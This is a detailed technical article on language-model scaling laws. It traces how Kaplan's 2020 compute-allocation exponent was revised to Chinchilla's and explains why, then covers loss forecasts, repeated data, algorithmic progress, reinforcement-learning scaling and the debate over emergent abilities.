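The parameter law held over six orders of magnitude and the compute law over eight. Changing a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. The formulas have no term for irreducible loss, and omitting it makes the fitted exponents too small. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

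Kaplan et al. based their practical advice on the model size that gave the lowest loss for each compute budget C. This size grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. Kaplan et al. also advised stopping training early, while the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

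Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained their laws as molecular theory explains the gas law. Until then, they wrote, it was "difficult to determine in what circumstances" the scaling laws could be trusted.

### A contradiction at larger scale

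Kaplan et al. also pointed out that their laws could not all hold at much larger scale. Under the compute law, loss falls as C^(−0.050). But if the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, the data law lets loss fall no faster than C^(−0.27 × 0.095), or about C^(−0.026). The exponent in the compute law is about twice as large, so at some point that law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text.

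Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two lines would cross at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten in either direction and expected the laws to fail at or before that point. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text.

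The crossing was far beyond their experiments, but developers approached it quickly. Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, used 5.76 × 10²³ operations, about two thirds of the number estimated for the crossing.

A contradiction between fitted laws shows that at least one is wrong somewhere, but not which one. In hindsight, the allocation rule is the obvious candidate. If tokens grow as C^0.5 instead of C^0.27, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^(−0.048), and the contradiction almost disappears.

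### Three estimates of the best size

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best size in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained models of each size for four different lengths, spanning a factor of 16. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss so far.
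- **IsoFLOP curves.** For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, they trained models of many sizes and plotted the final loss against size. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size.
- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best size from the constants.

| Estimate | Exponent for model size | 80% interval |
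|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | not given |

An exponent near 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which keeps the ratio constant at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP experiment on another collection of web text, where they got an exponent of 0.50, and on computer code, where they got 0.53.

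Hoffmann et al. then tested the 2020 law against their own. For a training run of 10²¹ operations, the 2020 law gave a best size of 4.68 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

The larger test used the same amount of compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for that amount of compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

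This comparison is less controlled than the small one. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and because it saw over four times as much text, it was more likely to have seen passages from the tests. There were only two models at this scale. Still, the smaller model did better in both comparisons, and Chinchilla was an extrapolation, with more than four times as many parameters as any model used in the fit.

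### Deriving the best size

The formula for the loss gives the exponent directly. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

For a fixed C, a larger N shrinks the parameter term A/N^α but leaves less compute for data, so the data term grows. The loss is lowest where a small change in N alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

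αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and solving for N gives

N = [αA/(βB)]^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

So N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). If the loss responds equally strongly to parameters and data, α = β and both exponents are 0.5. If β is larger than α, the data term shrinks faster, so more of any extra compute should go into parameters. E doesn't affect the split given the other constants, but a wrong value of E during the fit distorts the estimates of those constants.

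Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and got A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The exponent is then 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.513. For Gopher's budget, C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², and raising it to this exponent gives about 6.0 × 10¹¹. The factor in square brackets, raised to its own power, is 0.120. Multiplying the two gives 72 billion parameters, which leaves compute for 1.3 trillion tokens. The original constants give a quite different answer.

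| Constants | α | β | Best size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refit agrees with Chinchilla's actual size and with the other two methods. The original constants don't, although they came from the same experiments.

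### What was wrong with the fit

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from a chart. Each dot's position gave a run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered data for 245 runs and excluded five that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

The main fault was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. It was set to stop when improvements became small enough, and Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller. One of the original study's lead researchers confirmed this.

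The same fault explains the strangely narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. To estimate the uncertainty, the team had refitted the formula to random samples of the runs. Each time, the program stopped close to where it started, so the estimates hardly differed. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a correctly estimated interval this narrow would require about 600,000 runs, and their own interval was about 50 times wider.

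Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made things worse because D is so large. At 100 billion tokens, D^0.0049 is 1.13, so the rounded formula makes the data term 13% too large.

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the formula predicted a smaller best model size than their other methods did. They attributed this to a slight curvature in how the best size grows with compute. The curvature may well exist, but the gap closed when the same formula was fitted properly, so curvature wasn't needed to explain it.

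Misjudging the best model size raises the loss less than one might expect. The table gives the refitted law's predictions for several ways of dividing roughly Gopher's compute budget between model size and training data. These predictions are extrapolations, since the largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
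| Size from the 2020 law | 485 billion | 0.2 trillion | 0.042 | 0.154 | 0.195 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| Size from the original constants | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.099 | 0.062 | 0.161 |

Gopher's excess loss came mostly from too little data, and by this law a compute-optimal model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. The 40-billion-parameter model would have had an excess loss only about 2% above the minimum, even though it is little more than half the best size. An IsoFLOP curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so a moderate error in model size raises the loss only slightly, but the lowest point is hard to locate.

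The refit left the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters uncertain for much larger compute budgets. At 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues found their law consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Uncounted parameters

None of this explains why Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trace most of the difference to the embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues had left these out of both N and C because models of different depths then fell on a single line.

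Embeddings make up a smaller share of a model's parameters as the model grows. For models with the proportions that DeepMind used, Pearce and Song found that a model with N non-embedding parameters has about 47,500 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. Embeddings are therefore 83% of the total when N is 1 million, half when N is about 10 million, and less than 5% when N is 1 billion.

Leaving out the embedding parameters reduces a model's apparent size and compute by the same factor. On a log-log plot of best model size against compute, this moves each point down and to the left along a line with a slope of 1. If the true slope is 0.5, the points end up below the true line, and the smallest models move farthest. A line fitted through the shifted points is therefore too steep.

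Pearce and Song checked whether the effect was large enough. They assumed the DeepMind formula was correct and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering the sizes in the 2020 study. Then they counted parameters and compute as that study had. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five real models ranging from 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, including embeddings. These gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

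The agreement is impressive, but the simulation extrapolates to models much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Its smallest model has about 440,000 parameters including embeddings, roughly a hundredth of the size of their smallest. The simulated points also did not follow an exact power law. Their slope changed with scale, so 0.74 and 0.78 were averages over the range that the 2020 study happened to cover.

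### One correction at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the problem by experiment. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs, and first copied the 2020 procedure as closely as they could. Then they changed one thing at a time. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

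| Procedure | Exponent | R² | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model converts the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 2020 study left this layer's operations out of its compute count. According to Porian and colleagues, leaving them out underestimates compute by about 10% for their larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

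Warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rises gradually from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At small compute budgets, the best training length was often shorter than this warmup. Small models had to train for longer than was optimal to complete it, so the estimated best model size at these budgets was too low. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

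Finally, they tuned the learning rate, the batch size (the number of tokens in each step) and one other optimizer setting for each model size. The original batch of about half a million tokens was so large that small models reached their optimal training length in only a few hundred steps. The law fitted to the tuned runs predicts an optimal model size for Chinchilla's compute budget that is within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size, although those runs used less than a ten-thousandth of that budget.

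Each of these faults changed the exponent because it affected small models more than large ones. A fault that shifted the best size by the same factor at every budget would not have changed the exponent. The budgets spanned a factor of about 2,000, so an estimate of the best size that was about six times too low at the smallest budget and correct at the largest would be enough to turn an exponent of 0.50 into 0.73.

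R² would not have warned anyone. It was above 0.99 at every stage, and highest for the exponent that was furthest from 0.5.

### Where the explanations differ

Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to counting and a minor part to other differences. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, counting explains 0.129 of the total change of 0.338, and warmup and optimizer settings explain most of the rest.

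Part of the disagreement arises because Pearce and Song set out to explain a different figure from Porian and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then used a formula to correct for their fixed batch size, which they knew was inefficient, and got 0.73. Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected figure, and Porian and colleagues the raw one. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the old way of counting, they got 0.717, very close to the corrected figure. Even so, they needed both changes to reach it.

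The experiments by Porian and colleagues are stronger evidence of how much each cause contributed, because they used about a thousand times as much compute as those of Pearce and Song and roughly matched the scale of the 2020 study. However, Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the results toward that ratio. They argue from their tuning data that the effect is small.

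Both teams reject the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues offered. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which reduces the final loss. The 2020 study used one schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for all its models. A loss measured after 5 billion tokens, for example, is then higher than it would have been if the rate had reached its minimum by then. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule much longer than the run raises the loss, and argued that this made short training runs look less effective than they were.

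They did not show that it changed the exponent, and later work found that it had little effect. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and they then reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song found that switching from a single schedule per model size to several raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, when it should have lowered it. Decay lowers the loss, and more so at larger budgets, but at a given budget it lowers the loss by similar amounts for models of different sizes, so the lowest point of the IsoFLOP curve hardly moves.

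Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.497, close to Chinchilla's, from losses they recorded partway through their runs. This counts against a related explanation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes the 2020 result to extrapolating from early training instead of from converged runs.

### A fault in the procedure

The exponent fell from 0.73 to 0.50 because the measurements changed, not because language models began to scale differently between 2020 and 2022. Porian and colleagues obtained both exponents from the same text and the same family of models by changing only how they trained the models and counted compute. The medieval refits of Ptolemy's solar model raise the same question of whether nature or the measurements changed. Dennard scaling, by contrast, ended because of the physics of transistors.

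The faults in the 2020 study also have less effect as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and large models are less sensitive to their settings. A forecaster who had dropped the smallest models and refitted the law would probably have found a lower exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues benefited partly from using larger models, since most of theirs had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million.

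Checking the loss alone might not have revealed the errors in the 2020 procedure. Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each compute budget, and the curve from that procedure nearly coincided with the one from the fully corrected procedure. The long warmup and large batches had made the losses too high, while leaving a layer out of the count had made the compute too low, and the two errors happened to cancel. A law can therefore forecast the loss well from compute and still be wrong about how to divide that compute between model size and training data.

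### Parabolas and Llama 3

IsoFLOP curves have since become probably the most popular way to estimate the best model size, because fitting a parabola is easy and never gets stuck in a local minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the method gives slightly wrong estimates even when the data contain no noise.

The reason is that an IsoFLOP curve is not a parabola. The loss rises at a rate set by α where models are too small and at a rate set by β where they are too large. Unless α and β are equal, one side is steeper, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola is in the wrong place. With the rounded DeepMind exponents, the estimated best size is off by about 0.3% if the tested sizes run from half to twice the best size, and by 4 or 5% if they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times it. This percentage is the same at every budget, so the fit gets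 the exponent right and only the constant in front of the power law wrong.

Larger errors arise when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. Czech and colleagues examined Meta's Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. They read the IsoFLOP measurements off a published chart and fitted them both with parabolas and with the full formula. For the largest model's compute budget, the parabolas gave a best number of tokens about 60% higher than the formula did. If the formula is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the compute. Czech and colleagues estimate that this waste would cost $1.4 million under their assumptions about chip speed and price, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

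After they removed budgets where the measurements were badly centred or showed too little curvature, the two methods gave nearly the same results. So most of the error came from the choice of model sizes rather than from the parabola. On the Chinchilla data the estimated waste was larger, at 37.9% of the budget, but similar filtering reduced it to 12.5%.

These costs matter mainly for the largest models. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss with a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many people to use a model may prefer a smaller one trained on far more data, because it is cheaper to run.

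The estimates of waste also depend on the formula being right, and newer formulas, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026), fit some sets of runs more closely. Czech and colleagues compared two extrapolations from the same small runs and did not train a second model at Llama 3's scale. The 60% is therefore the difference between two forecasts, either of which could be the less accurate.

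## How well loss forecasts have held at larger scale

Developers plan large training runs around forecasts of the final loss, but few have published a forecast together with the result. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. OpenAI fitted L = aC^b + c, a power law with a floor, to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any early results, and measured the loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data. On the published chart, GPT-4 lies almost exactly on the curve. OpenAI didn't publish the amount of compute or a numerical error, so outsiders can't say exactly how accurate the forecast was.

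Marin, a project that develops language models in public, fitted a scaling law to training runs of up to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. It then registered a loss forecast for a run of 10²³ operations that would train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the same series, reports that the forecast's error was within 0.2%.

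The team also preregistered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here 16 billion of 129 billion). Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the run's loss was lower than forecast, which is still a forecasting error.

A test in another field gave similar results. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to transformers trained on particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, and then trained five more models to check the law.

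| Forecast | Largest fitted run (operations) | Largest target run | Ratio | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not published | not published | at least 10,000 | no figure published |
| Marin, 25 billion parameters | 3 × 10²⁰ | 10²³ | about 300 | within 0.2% |
| Particle physics, five models | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 113 | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst |

These percentages make the forecasts look better than they are, because most of a large model's loss is irreducible. If a developer always divides compute C optimally between parameters and data, the excess over the irreducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the exponent is −0.178, and at 10²³ operations the excess is about 0.21 out of a total loss of 2.03. An error of 0.2% in the total is therefore 2% of the excess, about the reduction that 11% more compute would produce. An error of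 2.3% in the total corresponds to at least a threefold difference in compute.

For language models, the forecasts whose errors have been published support extrapolation over about two and a half orders of magnitude. GPT-4 would extend that to four, but it is a single run, and OpenAI might not have published the forecast if it had failed.

The largest commercial models are trained at still larger scale. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A model trained with close to 10²⁶ operations would use 1,000 times as much compute as Marin's largest runs. The companies probably have longer records of their own. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities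 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Letting size and data interact

The Chinchilla formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The researchers behind *Skaling* checked this on the Farseer grid, a public set of 404 training runs. They found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. To allow for this, they raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

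L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. The fitted values of k on their two main grids were between 0.31 and 0.45.

They then sorted Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, and fitted each law to the rest. The table gives the average errors on the 112 held-out runs.

| Law | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All |
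|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5 constants) | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Farseer (9 constants) | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Skaling (6 constants) | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| Separate power law for each group | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |

The Chinchilla formula did worst between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, which includes the usual recommendation of 20. Its R² on held-out runs inside the fitted range was still 0.995. A plain power law in compute did slightly better than Skaling in this middle range. A developer who always uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters therefore loses little by fitting a plain power law, although that power law can't show which ratio to use.

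Skaling's advantage was uneven when forecasts reached further beyond the fitted data. On three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the researchers' own grid, Skaling's error was 0.70% and Chinchilla's was 5.17%. On seven runs well beyond the Farseer grid, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.31% and 2.46%. Skaling's error on those seven runs fell to 1.51% when the researchers fitted the formula to only the lowest-compute tenth or so of the data. More data should not make a forecast worse, so seven runs are probably too few to rank the formulas this finely.

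The new formula also doesn't settle the value of the irreducible loss, E. On Farseer data, the fitted value drops from 0.45 under the Chinchilla formula to 0.03 under Skaling. The researchers do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of the runs is large enough for its loss to level off, so a lower k and a higher E can explain the same flattening. One order of magnitude beyond the data, the two formulas give recommended ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of about ten.

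### What has to stay fixed

Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that a fitted law applies to one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe. The recipe includes the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and how developers choose these settings. The forecaster also has to keep the test text and tokenizer the same, because loss per token depends on both.

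A fixed recipe can change its settings with scale if the changes follow a fixed rule. Marin's recipe multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion/T)^0.3 for a run of T tokens, which is a factor of 0.19 at 600 billion tokens. If the team had kept the learning rate that suited its small runs, the large run's loss would probably have ended above the forecast curve.

A loss forecast assumes a particular training recipe, and it has failed if a larger model trained with that recipe misses the predicted loss. If developers change the recipe and get a lower loss, the forecast may still have been right for the old recipe. They could find out only by running the old recipe at the new scale, and few would pay for that.

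OpenAI's recent losses show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a scaling law has failed or a company has changed how it trains its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had gone two years without scaling up pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster decline isn't evidence against a scaling law, because a scaling law predicts loss from compute under a single training recipe, not from the date.

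### Repeated text

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model sees each token once, which is becoming harder to arrange. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2026 training sets would match the entire stock of public human-written text. Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text several times.

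In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this, which Caballero and colleagues reproduce. It replaces the number of tokens with an effective number,

D′ = U·[1 + d(1 − e^(−(R−1)/d))]

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes through them, and d is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique text, almost as much as fresh data. Forty passes are worth about 15 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. The formula discounts parameters in a similar way when a model is too large for its unique data.

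Under this formula more repetition never hurts, but real models eventually overfit, which means that they memorise the training text and get worse on new text. Bryant and Liu include overfitting in their formula:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

T is the number of training tokens, including repeats. The last term in h represents overfitting and grows when a model is large for its amount of unique text. L₀, about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. When h is small, the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's.

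Bryant and Liu fitted several formulas to the 90% of runs with the least compute and tested them on the rest. The Chinchilla formula's typical error was about 2% on the original Chinchilla runs and on Farseer, but 9% on Muennighoff's repeated-data runs. The 2023 formula did only slightly better on the repeated-data runs, at 8%. Bryant and Liu's own formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests across language and other fields. However, Baron and colleagues generally got better fits on their own runs from a rival formula that Lovelace and colleagues proposed in 2026. That formula adds a penalty to the Chinchilla loss that is zero for a single pass over the data and rises with the number of passes and the size of the model.

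Other forecasts with repeated data vary widely in accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million. The paper describes the law as transferring cleanly, but the typical error was about 8%, far above Marin's. *InfoLaw* (2026) also accounts for the quality of the text. Its average error was 0.15%, and its largest 0.96%, on new mixtures of text and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, larger than any in the fit.

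Training on repeated data also provides a clear case of a fitted loss curve that reflected the training recipe rather than a limit of the data. When Baron and colleagues followed Lovelace's recipe with 100 million unique tokens, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations, and the fitted law predicted that more compute would raise it. The recipe used the same weight decay at every scale, a setting that limits overfitting by pulling parameters toward zero. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, found that the best weight decay for repeated data was 30 times the standard value. With that change, the loss fell steadily as a power law in the number of parameters.

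Baron and colleagues fitted a rule for weight decay, which rises as N^0.40 and R^0.66. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Together these changes lowered the loss to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and to below 3.20 at 10²⁰. They tested their prescriptions at up to 12 times the compute of the fitted runs, a much shorter extrapolation than the single-pass curves have been tested on.

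### Algorithms that shift or tilt the curve

Suppose the excess loss is aC^(−b), and a new optimizer gives the same result with a third of the compute. The excess becomes a(3C)^(−b), a line parallel to the original on logarithmic axes. With b = 0.178, the excess falls by 18% at every scale. At 10²³ operations, the total loss falls by nearly 2%, about ten times the error in Marin's forecast. A developer can measure a shift like this on small models and apply it to large ones. An improvement that changes b changes the line's slope, so its benefit at one scale poorly predicts its benefit at another.

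In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how changes to a model's architecture affect the slope of loss against compute. They removed several changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, including newer ways of normalising signals and encoding word positions, and the slope barely changed. The slope did differ between transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

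Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. They attribute 88% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and the later move from Kaplan's allocation of compute to Chinchilla's. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had got a misleading exponent for the best model size from small models, and this estimate depends on exponents from models that are mostly even smaller. The evidence that the LSTM and transformer scaling lines have different slopes is stronger than the evidence for the 2023 estimate.

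### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the approaches that score well become more likely. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of this training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Even a perfect forecast of o3's pretraining loss would not have predicted that gain.

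Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of held-out problems that a model solves with

P = P₀ + (A − P₀)/[1 + (M/C)^B]

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, P₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours closely.

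That is an extrapolation by a factor of two, compared with 300 for Marin's pretraining forecast. Extrapolating further is risky because early results reveal little about the ceiling. While C is much smaller than M, the gain is approximately (A − P₀)(C/M)^B, so a high ceiling with a large M fits the early results as well as a lower ceiling with a smaller M. Khatri and colleagues found that training methods differed in their ceilings, and that some methods that did better than others at small budgets did worse at large ones.

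## From loss to capabilities and calendar trends

A developer may forecast a model's loss to within 0.2% and still not know whether the model will be able to add four-digit numbers. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and only a few of them depend on any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on those tokens. If it learns to add perfectly, its loss on them falls to zero, but the average falls by only 0.00023. If the average loss is 2, a forecast error of 0.2% is 0.004, about 17 times as large as that drop.

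### Ten tokens in a row

How researchers score a task also affects how progress looks. Under exact match scoring, a model gets credit only if every token in its answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. In this example, the loss on each answer token, −ln p, halves with each tenfold increase in compute.

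| Compute | Loss on answer tokens | Tokens right | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero and the third would get about two right. A chart of these scores would be flat and then turn sharply upward, and no one could predict the turn from the flat part. But the logarithm of the exact-match rate is −10 times the loss, so a researcher who measured the loss on the answers at the first three scales could have forecast the exact-match rate at the other three. Measuring the exact-match rate directly is much harder, because the second model would need about 30,000 questions to get ten right.

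### The dispute over emergence

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if smaller language models lack them and larger ones have them, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these apparent jumps came mostly from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, one of which was exact match. When Schaeffer's team scored arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, or used enough questions to detect very low success rates, the same models improved smoothly with size.

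This explains how a score can jump while the underlying ability improves smoothly, but it doesn't show that every ability improves smoothly. Du (2024) found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous scores, and concluded that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't predict every ability. Lourie and colleagues similarly argue that, in the later literature, well-chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity.

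A smooth score such as per-token accuracy may also be the wrong thing to forecast. A program with one wrong token often doesn't run, so its user cares about exact match. Converting per-token accuracy into exact match requires knowing how errors cluster. In the table, getting 82% of tokens right gives only 14% of answers right because the errors are independent. If the model instead got some answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, the same per-token accuracy would give 82% of answers right.

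Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason. Suppose that as a model grows, the probability it gives to the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.40, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Its loss on the right option has improved, but it now picks the wrong one. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options.

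### Equal loss and equal ability

Lourie and other researchers reanalysed published results in 2025 and found that scores scaled predictably on only 39% of tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiation. On the other tasks, scores sometimes rose suddenly, fell as models got larger, or fell before rising.

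The criterion is fairly strict, since it excludes tasks that follow a smooth curve of some other shape. But a forecaster has to choose the shape in advance, so a curve that becomes straight only under a transformation chosen after seeing the results is of little use.

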